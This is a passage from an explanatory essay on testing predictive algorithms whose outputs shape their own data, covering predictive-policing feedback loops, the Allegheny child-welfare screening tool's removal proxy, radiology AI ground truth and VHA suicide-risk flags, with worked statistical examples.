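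A marked box amounts to a claim that crimes of certain types are more likely there than elsewhere during that shift. One quiet shift doesn't refute the claim, but it would count against the software if, over many shifts, its boxes contained no more crime than the same number chosen by a human analyst. However, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that the formula uses only recorded incidents, so it predicts where the police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

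### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts each have 10 incidents a day that an officer would discover if present and that nobody else would report. By chance, the records start at 11 and 10. Each day the police patrol only the district with the higher record and add the 10 incidents they find there. After ten days the records stand at 111 and 10, although crime is equal, because no officer has visited the second district.

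A manager who checked these forecasts would find them correct every day, because the police recorded more crime in the first district, as the software predicted. The manager would also see that district's share of the record rise from 52% to 92%, which would look like growing evidence.

Police forces don't usually send every patrol to one place, so Ensign and colleagues study a milder rule, in which the chance of patrolling a district equals its share of recorded incidents. They model it with an urn that holds one red ball for each incident recorded in the first district and one black ball for each in the second. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the district it represents. If they find an incident, they add another ball of the same colour.

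When crime is equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 11 red balls and 10 of the other colour, the final share follows a Beta(11, 10) distribution and is between about 32% and 73% in 95% of cases. The final split of patrols between the districts in the example varies more, because each visit adds 10 incidents, so the first few visits matter more. It follows a Beta(1.1, 1) distribution, with a 19% chance that one of the two districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

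If patrols are assigned in proportion to new records, even a slight difference in crime between two districts eventually sends every patrol to the busier one. Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of finding an incident in one district and 11% in the other. If patrols start out evenly split, about 52% of new records come from the busier district. Once it has 52% of the patrols, it supplies 55% of new records. Its share keeps growing because, until it has every patrol, its share of new records is always larger than its share of patrols.

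That result describes an infinitely long run. With rates this close, the busier district's record would have to grow about 31-billion-fold, on the model's average path, before the district received even 90% of the patrols. The runaway is much faster when crime rates differ more. It is also much faster when the software discards old records, because new records then make up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving practically all of them.

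### Correcting the record for patrols

If police patrol one district on 90% of days and another on 10%, they will discover nine times as many incidents in the first even when crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the discovered incidents before the software learns from them. The more likely the police were to patrol a district, the more of its incidents they discard. Here they would keep 10% of the incidents from the first district and 90% from the second:

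0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9

Each district then contributes in proportion to its actual crime. In the simulations, the corrected urn settled at the true share. PredPol's own algorithm had varied widely from run to run. After the correction, its forecasts moved to around the true share but were still noisy.

The police can get the same result without discarding anything if they divide each count by the probability of a patrol. Suppose they visit the second district on one day in ten, chosen at random, and the first district on the other days. After 100 days they will have found about 900 incidents in the first district and 100 in the second. Dividing 900 by 0.9 and 100 by 0.1 gives 1,000 for each. Under the original rule, the probability for the second district was zero, and weighting can't recover incidents that nobody looked for. A force that wants to detect a self-confirming loop therefore has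 to send some patrols to places the software didn't choose and log the probabilities.

The correction also requires knowing how each incident entered the record. Someone who reports a burglary would probably have called the police regardless of how many patrols were in the area, so giving her report less weight would introduce a new error. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues concede that it may fail if they don't, for example if officers search more people in one district than in the other.

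### When the data come from victims

Two of PredPol's founders have replied that their system is less exposed to this loop. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler argue that most such software forecasts crimes like burglary and robbery, which the public usually reports. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) estimates that about 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and 6% from police at the scene. The Oakland simulation used drug offences, which seldom have a victim to report them.

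Ensign and colleagues answer that victims' reports weaken the loop but can't remove it. Their own formula suggests that the reports weaken it considerably. If the software gives equal weight to reported and discovered incidents, the busier Oakland district ends up with about 60% of the patrols. The correct share is 56.7%, and the district would get 100% if the software learned from discoveries alone. For a less similar pair of districts, the result is 66% instead of 61%. These are modest errors, but the formula assumes that victims report crime at the same rate everywhere.

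Victims don't report crime at the same rate in every district. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used survey data on crime and reporting in Bogotá to simulate predictive policing. The predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where more victims went to the police. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the software will send twice as many patrols to the first. Weighting by patrol probability can't correct this error, because it comes from differences in reporting rather than from patrols.

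Such an error can grow through a feedback loop only if patrols change how much people report, which is plausible. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents were more willing to report crime if they saw the police as just and legitimate. Surveys can measure underreporting by asking residents about crimes they did not report. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. This needs no survey, but an area's records may differ because its crime is different.

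Simpler methods can produce the loop too. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps of Baltimore over 300 simulated days. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and in half of the eight settings victims also reported 40% of crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. They conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, but on one measure of racial bias a map of the past month's crimes changed fastest in most settings. Sometimes the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods. Because the simulation treats Baltimore's police records as the true crimes, it can't measure any bias already in those records.

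### The Los Angeles experiments

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm against police analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In three areas they ran silent tests, counting the crimes in the chosen boxes without giving those boxes to officers. The algorithm and the analysts each chose 20 boxes per 12-hour shift.

| Area | Crimes in the algorithm's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes | Expected with random boxes |
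|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 1.0% |

The algorithm did better in all three places, and patrols can't explain the result because none were sent to its boxes. The algorithm still missed more than 90% of recorded crime.

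The field trials covered three Los Angeles police divisions and 510 division-days between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 3.9% of crimes on days when officers had its map, compared with 4.7% in the silent test. If patrols had been adding many crimes to the record, the share should have been higher than in the silent test. The lower share may mean that patrols deterred crime, which would make the prediction performative, like a successful sepsis alert, but a difference this small could also be chance.

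The best-known result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, comes from a regression of each division's daily crime count on the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days with the algorithm's map, 1,000 extra minutes were associated with about one fewer crime, a statistically significant reduction. On days with the analyst's map, the estimated reduction was about half as large and not significant. But the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, and Brantingham and colleagues accept that they can't show from the data that the algorithm reduced crime more. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, nevertheless presents the 7.4% as a significant improvement over patrols based on analysts' predictions.

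The 7.4% figure has another weakness, because the draw determined which map officers got but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had free time, and they probably had less of it on days with more crime. Long patrols would therefore coincide with low crime even if patrols prevented nothing.

Comparing the two kinds of day directly avoids this problem. The Foothill division had 346 targeted crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The regression estimates imply a difference of about 4%, or 14 crimes in Foothill, but the standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is about 26, so the trial was too small to tell whether the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts. *Was the pope to blame?* raises the question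 of whether, in a later experiment, property crimes in such small places were too rare for a trial to give a statistically clear answer.

Brantingham and colleagues also found that officers in the Los Angeles trials made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but no more per recorded crime. The racial breakdown of arrests did not differ significantly between the two, and total arrests in the divisions did not rise. The extra arrests in the boxes probably had little effect on later forecasts because the algorithm was trained on records of burglary and car crime. If it had been trained on arrests, the extra ones would have fed directly into later forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism may be justified for systems that use data on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

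The algorithm's boxes also moved less than the analyst's. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Lasting crime problems would produce this pattern, but so would a self-confirming loop. Two of the researchers in the field trials co-founded PredPol and three more sat on its advisory board, which makes independent tests valuable.

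### Plainfield

Journalists ran such a test with records from Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares crime reports with 23,760 predictions that Geolitica made between February and December 2018. Plainfield's police had bought the software but said they rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. The journalists removed the 129 predictions for which officers had visited the box in time, so this was in effect another silent test. They counted a prediction as successful if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted box during the predicted shift.

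Of the software's 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were successful, as were about 0.1% of its 10,141 burglary predictions. Overall, the predictions matched 34 (10%) of the 336 reported crimes of the types it forecast.

The software could never have scored much higher than 0.6%, because only 139 robberies and aggravated assaults were reported. Even if each had fallen in exactly one box, the success rate would have been 2.4%. A low PPV is normal when software makes thousands of predictions of a rare event.

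A fairer test compares Geolitica's boxes with the same number of boxes placed at random. Plainfield covers about 6 square miles, so each 600-foot box in the analysis covered about 0.2% of the city for half a day. About 3 of the 139 robberies and assaults and 4 of the 116 burglaries would have fallen inside random boxes, compared with 20 and 8 inside Geolitica's. The Markup's description of the software as slightly better than throwing darts at a map therefore seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

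But software can beat random boxes and still not be worth buying. Crime clusters in a few places that local officers already know, and a free map of last year's robberies might also have caught 20. The Markup quotes a police chief in Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, who wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions themselves. The analysis did not compare the software with a simple hot-spot map, which would have been the most useful test.

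The hit rate also can't show whether patrols would have prevented crime, or whether a feedback loop would have developed, because hardly any patrols followed the predictions. It doesn't cover unreported crime either. Plainfield's records did not distinguish incidents reported by officers from those reported by the public, so the police could not have applied Ensign and colleagues' correction.

The feedback loop may have been weak elsewhere too. In an earlier analysis of 11 police departments, The Markup found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had made a prediction for that day. If officers ignore the predictions, the predictions don't affect the data in the way the urn model assumes.

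None of this led to a corrected version of the software. Shortly before The Markup published its analysis, news came out that Geolitica would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, but told The Markup that it had not bought the prediction model's source code.

### Retraining on records the software has influenced

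PredPol updates its forecasts daily, but the same problem can arise when an organisation retrains a model once a year. Ensign and colleagues mention hiring, where an employer learns only how the people it hired perform. These selective labels leave gaps in the training data. Software can also change how recorded cases are described, because the people who write the records have seen its output.

Suppose hospital software suggests pneumonia for 100 patients, 60 of whom have it. The doctors reject half of the 40 wrong suggestions and accept the rest, so the records show 80 cases. The software's positive predictive value appears to be 80%, and a new version trained on these records gives similar patients an 80% probability of pneumonia. If doctors see the higher figure and accept three-quarters of the wrong suggestions as a result, the records will show 90 cases and the third version will give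 a probability of 90%, although the true share is still 60%. The hospital could discover this by asking specialists to diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing either the suggestion or the first doctor's conclusion.

Retraining can also remove a useful warning. In the earlier hospital ward example, 40 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without an alert and 20 with one. Suppose the hospital sends an alert for any predicted risk above 30% and trains each new version of the model only on records made while the previous version was in use.

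| Version | Risk learned from the records | Alert? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 of 100 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 of 100 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 of 100 |

Every second version fails the patients, even though each version describes its training data accurately. A new version trained only on the outcomes in Ansari and colleagues' simulation of successful alerts would also go wrong. It would rank many of the patients backwards, placing those whom treatment had saved near the bottom.

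A holdout group gives the next version some training records that the alert did not affect. If the hospital withholds alerts from 5% of flagged patients, it can count each of those patients 20 times in training, much as the police can weight incidents from a district they seldom visit. At a minimum, the hospital should store the software's version and output with every record, along with whether the user saw the output before writing. Otherwise nobody can later tell which records the old version influenced.

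### Use in 2025 and 2026

Police forces still use crime forecasting. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in England as an example in deployment. The paper lists feedback loops among the risks and describes arrests as a poor proxy for offending.

Much of the new investment is in investigative tools. In June 2026 the British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop and test AI for police in England and Wales, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report. The early examples are tools that search video footage and translate documents.

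The same report describes a pilot in Sarasota, Florida, where University of South Florida researchers and the city's police began testing a forecasting system in February 2026. The system is meant to help place patrols in real time, so they could soon affect its data. From the start of the pilot, the police would need to log where they send patrols, the probability of sending them there, and who reported each incident, because they would struggle to reconstruct this later.

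## Child-welfare screening: no agreed right answer

Two experienced child-welfare workers can read the same file and disagree about whether the child is in danger, whereas people mostly agree on what a burglary is, even though burglary records may be incomplete. Later events may not settle the disagreement. If the agency does nothing and nobody reports the family again, the child may have been safe, or abuse may have gone unnoticed.

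Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used software to help with such judgements. Its child-welfare hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For most calls, a screener decides whether the agency should investigate the family. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) gives the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the children and adults named in the call. These records include earlier contact with child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health services.

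*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes a first version that combined two models. One estimated the probability that the agency would remove the child from home within two years, and the other estimated the probability that someone would report the child again if the screener closed the case. Screeners saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the call. Version 2, which replaced the first version at the end of 2018, uses only the removal model. A score of 20 places a child among the 5% with the highest estimated probability of removal. If the agency removed these children no more often than children with a score of 10, that would count against the ranking. The AUROC is 0.76, so the model ranks children by probability of removal fairly well.

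Allegheny County has described the score in two ways. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) calls it the likelihood of a later foster-care placement. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls it the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The second claim is much harder to test because the county has a record of every foster-care placement but not of every harm.

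### Removal as a stand-in for danger

The developers chose to predict a child's removal from home because removal requires a court order and usually follows a serious safety problem. They dropped the second model, which predicted repeated calls, partly because such calls can come from a custody dispute. That model also overrepresented Black children and added nothing to the removal model's ability to predict injuries.

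But removal is also the agency's own decision. In a hypothetical county, two neighbourhoods have the same number of children in danger, but staff remove children more readily from the first.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 500 | 500 |
| In danger | 50 | 50 |
| In danger and removed | 40 | 20 |
| Not in danger but removed | 10 | 5 |
| Share removed | 10% | 5% |

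A model trained on these removals would score children in A at twice the risk of children in B. It would look well calibrated against next year's removals too, as long as staff kept the same habits. Yet in A alone, the records would mislabel 10 endangered children as safe and 10 safe children as endangered. If the higher scores also led to more investigations and removals in A, they would create a self-confirming loop.

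The score may also measure something different from what the screener is judging. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that the AFST predicts a long-term outcome, while welfare workers focus on whether the child is safe now. For example, a child staying with a grandmother may be safe tonight but still have a high two-year risk.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for what the decision-maker cares about and Y for the proxy in the records. It identifies five problems that can make Y differ from Y*.

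| Problem | Example at a child-welfare hotline |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error: the proxy differs systematically from the target | An endangered child stays at home and counts as safe |
| Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome | An investigator arranges drug treatment for a parent, and the child no longer needs to be removed |
| Selective labels: some decisions leave no outcome to record | Nobody investigates, so nobody learns whether the agency would have removed the child |
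| Selection bias: the cases with outcomes differ from the rest | Screeners mostly investigate families with long records, so the training data contain few others |
| Confounding: something outside the data affects both the decision and the outcome | A caller describes a bruise, which leads to an investigation and then a removal, but the model has no data on bruises |

Only the first problem can arise when the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when software estimates a child's age from an X-ray. All five can arise with the AFST. Its developers trained version 2 on investigated cases, about 56% of the records they had extracted, but the county also uses it to score the others.

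Guerdan and colleagues divide the developers' work into two steps. A measurement model specifies how the recorded data stand for Y*, and a prediction model learns to predict the resulting proxy. Developers can test the prediction model on cases kept out of the training data, but they can't test the measurement model that way because no case has a recorded Y*. The AFST's measurement model equates removal with danger, and its AUROC of 0.76 can't support that assumption. Guerdan and colleagues also propose the Oracle Test, a thought experiment about what concerns would remain if a model predicted the proxy perfectly. A perfect AFST would predict every removal, including the mistaken ones.

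Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that the model might be predicting the agency's response instead of harm to children. To check, they linked the county's referrals to records from the hospital that most local children use. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of a later hospital visit for high-risk children divided by the odds for other children.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
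|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the score predicts more than the agency's own behaviour. The researchers included cancer as a placebo test, because abuse doesn't cause it. A link with cancer would suggest that the score also reflected something else, such as how often a family goes to hospital. They found no strong link and concluded that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

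That conclusion is too strong. The 95% confidence interval for the cancer odds ratio among all children is 0.95 to 1.61, so the link could be as large as the one for abusive injury. Among non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer is higher than the one for abusive injury, and its interval excludes 1.

### Staff who saw the wrong scores

While the first version of the AFST was in use, a technical fault gave some screeners the wrong score. Database queries sometimes returned zero instead of the true value, so a parent with a long record could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data from August 2016 to December 2017 to compare the scores staff had seen with scores recalculated later. Most were the same or close. But a removal score of 18 or more labeled a case "mandatory", and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval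 to close it without an investigation, so even a small error near 18 could change whether approval was required.

Screeners paid attention to the tool. Among cases with a recalculated removal score of at least 18, they investigated 58% before the tool was deployed and 71% afterwards. But they overrode the mandatory label in 34% of the cases that had it, and in 43% of the cases that had it by mistake.

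They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. When the score was too high, a similarly clear pattern appeared only in the highest band.

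De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners could do this because they had heard the call and could still open the underlying records, which were correct. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people hired later might rely on it more.

The study counts a screener as right when the decision fits the recalculated score, which is a prediction of removal or another report. Screeners and the model use many of the same records, so the decision and the score could match and both be wrong about the child. The recalculation also used some information that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. If investigations supplied some of that information and it raised the recalculated scores, screeners would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

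The county fixed the queries and was open about the fault, which the researchers say is uncommon. Staff can find a fault like this without knowing which children are in danger. They could recalculate a sample of scores every night, or run a known-answer test with an invented family. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't reproduce the faulty scores and could study them only because the county had kept them.

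Overrides might also serve as a warning, but only if staff report their doubts and someone follows them up. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on past records or lacked context. This may often be true, but caseworkers could give the same explanation for a wrong score caused by a database fault.

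### Evaluations, criticism and the county's replies

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children referred before the AFST with about 34,000 referred after it. They counted an investigation as accurate if the agency took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a decision to close the case as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. Investigations became more accurate, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children. Decisions to close cases may have become slightly less accurate. The AFST was also meant to make screeners more consistent, but the evaluation found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners it could compare.

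These results are hard to interpret because the county changed its rules on home visits at the same time, and because "further action" is itself a decision by the agency. If staff became more willing to open cases for families with high scores, that would look like greater accuracy in the evaluation.

A randomised trial of a sister tool in Colorado gives better evidence. The tool also predicts removal within two years, and the trial randomised whether teams of social workers could see a household's score (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers measured harm from statewide hospital records, which the child-welfare agency doesn't control. They left out the first 30 days because an investigation can itself lead to medical care. Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams investigated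 the same share of families overall. An index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

This result is promising but not conclusive. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the index, whose p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial is also part of a research programme led by two of the AFST's developers. Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't show that removal is a good measure of danger, because teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score may have let teams concentrate on the new allegation instead of searching through a family's history. Allegheny's screeners may not benefit in the same way, because the Colorado teams made their decisions in group discussions.

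Critics also object to whom the tool covers and who had a say in it. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites Virginia Eubanks's argument in *Automating Inequality* that such tools oversample the poor. A family that pays for private treatment has fewer county records than one that uses public services. Version 2 no longer uses public-benefit records, but the developers removed them because the data had changed, and it still uses records of jail and behavioural health services.

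*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that the AFST's predicted decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. It also cites a study in which screeners knew little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) criticises the county's consultation. The county held six public meetings about the project, but the outside stakeholders named in its process evaluation were mainly professionals and organisations, such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge.

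Allegheny County replies that an independent ethical review found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Critics who object to using removal as the measure of accuracy are unlikely to accept this. The county says the AFST is still in use. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry has been open since 2022 without public findings, but the source is a campaigning newsletter, and the claim needs official confirmation.

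### When experts supply the answers

An agency could avoid the removal proxy by asking experienced workers to judge a set of cases and treating their verdicts as ground truth. Medical AI often relies on experts in this way. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, where managers who were themselves radiologists were testing five AI tools. The reported accuracies below are AUROCs, except for the brain tumour figures, which measure how well two outlines overlap.

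| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tumour outlines | 0.79–0.91 | Experts' outlines, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |
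| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85–0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |

None of the five tools met expectations in the hospital's own tests. One manager complained that the brain-tumour tool had included half the scalp in its outline. When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the tools used less information than radiologists do, and that some of the comparisons that made the tools look impressive were unfair to people. In the mammogram study, the radiologists did not look at patients' earlier images, which kept the comparison with the software equal but would be malpractice in a real clinic.

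Then the managers began to doubt their own labels. Radiologists often disagree about bone age, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. The hospital had tested the two breast tools against a weaker standard than the developers had, mostly using one radiologist's opinion instead of biopsies and long follow-up. When a tool and the radiologist disagreed, a biopsy might have shown that the tool was right. One manager said that the mammogram tool and the radiologist were both often wrong.

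The tests therefore don't prove that the breast tools were inaccurate. Lebovitz and colleagues' findings come from observation and interviews in one hospital. They are good evidence of how managers lost confidence in the reported figures, but they can't show how common such failures are.

The limit that experts' errors place on measured accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose two screeners each decide correctly whether a child is in danger 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

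0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

Suppose two screeners each make the right decision on whether to investigate in 85% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 74.5% of cases. If the agency tests software against one screener's decisions, even perfect software will score only 85%, because it will disagree with every mistake the screener makes. Software that repeats the screener's mistakes can score higher.

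| Software | Actually correct | Agrees with screener A | Agrees with screener B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Repeats half of A's mistakes | 92.5% | 92.5% | 79.8% |
| Repeats all of A's mistakes | 85% | 100% | 74.5% |

If A supplies the labels, the ranking is backwards. Testing against B corrects it, so an evaluator should use labels from people whose decisions the software didn't learn from. But this works only if B makes different mistakes. Two screeners who trained in the same office may share a mistaken belief. In the extreme case, they would be wrong about the same 15% of children, and software that copied them would score 100% against both. The same limit applies when physicians rate a language model's advice.

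### Testing without an agreed answer

An agency can test a score against several proxies, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. The AFST's hospital study is an example. The agency could report separately how well the score predicts removals, confirmed allegations, new reports and injuries. If the score does well on all of them, no single flawed record can explain the result. But removals, confirmed allegations and new reports all depend partly on the agency or on people's willingness to report a family, so they may share a bias. When the results differ, somebody must decide which outcome matters most. Grimon and Mills reasonably gave equal weight to six kinds of hospital visit, but no data could show that this was the right choice.

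Evaluators can also record disagreement among experts instead of replacing it with a majority vote. Suppose three screeners, each right 85% of the time with independent errors, judge 1,000 cases. They will be unanimous in about 618 and wrong in about 3 of those. In the other 382 they will split two to one, and the majority will be wrong in about 57. With the individual votes, evaluators can hold the software to a high standard on the unanimous cases and treat the split ones as uncertain.

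*Leveraging Expert Consistency* similarly uses agreement. According to Guerdan and colleagues, its method uses the experts' decision as the label where they are consistent and the recorded outcome elsewhere. This assumes that consistent experts are right, which fails if they share a prejudice. Calling the minority's votes errors is also misleading when screeners disagree about values. One screener may think an empty fridge justifies an investigation, while another thinks the family needs food.

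Later review can settle more of the facts. The agency could draw a random sample of cases, including ones it closed, and ask reviewers to judge them a year later using medical, school and police records but without seeing the score. Breast radiology can similarly check diagnoses against biopsies and long-term follow-up, though the hospital in Lebovitz and colleagues' study mostly did without them because of the cost. Child-welfare reviewers would have less information about families whom nobody investigated. They would also have to judge what the screener could have known at the time, or hindsight would make later injuries look more predictable than they were. Even with complete files, two reviewers could agree on what happened in a home but disagree on whether the agency should have stepped in.

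The remaining option is to test narrower claims that all parties accept. The hospital went ahead with the chest X-ray tool partly because it only moved urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. Managers could tolerate some false alarms as long as the tool didn't miss urgent patients. For the AFST, the claims might be that the displayed score matches a recalculated one, or that children with high scores have more hospital visits for injuries in the following year. Critics and supporters could agree in advance on what would refute either claim.

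Such tests don't determine what the county should do with a correct score. Suppose everyone accepts that three of every 100 families scoring above some threshold will have a child in hospital with a serious injury within a year. A doctor who has treated such injuries may want the county to investigate all 100, while a parent who has been through an investigation may think that is far too many.

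## Suicide-risk flags: very rare outcomes

Suicide is a clearer outcome than danger to a child, although the cause of a death is sometimes unclear. But it is so rare, even among people at high risk, that a clinic can use a risk score for decades without seeing enough deaths to know whether the score works.

The VHA uses CAN scores to rank veterans by their risk of hospitalisation or death, and a separate model to estimate their risk of suicide. Since 2017 it has used the suicide model in REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment), a programme that identifies the patients at highest estimated risk so that clinicians can review their care. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the programme has flagged more than 130,000 veterans.

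### From the score to the phone call

Once a month, the software estimates each patient's probability of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. The original version was a logistic regression with 61 inputs, including past suicide attempts, diagnoses, medicines and emergency visits. It flagged the top 0.1% of patients at each of 141 facilities, or about 6,300 people nationally. Because the ranking is local, a flagged patient at one facility may have a lower estimated risk than an unflagged patient at another.

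*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows a flag. A coordinator finds the patient's name on a dashboard and tells the clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. The clinician may add closer monitoring or a safety plan, which sets out what the patient will do in a suicidal crisis. Staff record each step, so the VHA can quickly check whether they are doing the work. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* (McCarthy) gives the figures up to 2021.

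| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Contact attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

These percentages measure the staff's work, and would look just as good if the software had chosen the patients at random. Testing the software means checking whether flagged patients are more likely than others to die by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) did this by recalculating the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 3.4 of 6,276 flagged patients died by suicide within 30 days, a PPV of 0.054%. That was 19 times the rate among other patients (95% confidence interval 12 to 31), so flagged patients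 were at higher risk. But of the 179 patients who died by suicide in an average month, 98.1% had no flag.

The PPV is higher over a longer period. In McCarthy and colleagues' study, 84 of 30,288 newly flagged patients (0.28%) died by suicide within six months.

### What one flag can tell a clinician

Suppose a health system has 1,000,000 patients, 300 of whom die by suicide each year. Its software flags the 1% with the highest scores, and 10% of the deaths occur in that group. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) found a similar share for the VHA, where the best algorithm they tried put 10.7% of suicides in the top 1% (*Developing practical suicide risk prediction model targeting high risk patients*).

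| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Suicides in a year | 30 | 270 |
| Rate | 0.3% | 0.027% |

A flagged patient is 11 times as likely to die by suicide as an unflagged one, but 9,970 of the 10,000 flagged patients will not. A particular patient being alive a year later is almost no evidence against the flag, because the chance of this is 99.7% if the patient's risk was 0.3% and 99.97% if it was only the average of 0.03%. A death is stronger evidence about the flag because it is ten times as likely at the higher risk, but about 3 of every 10,000 patients chosen at random would also die by suicide.

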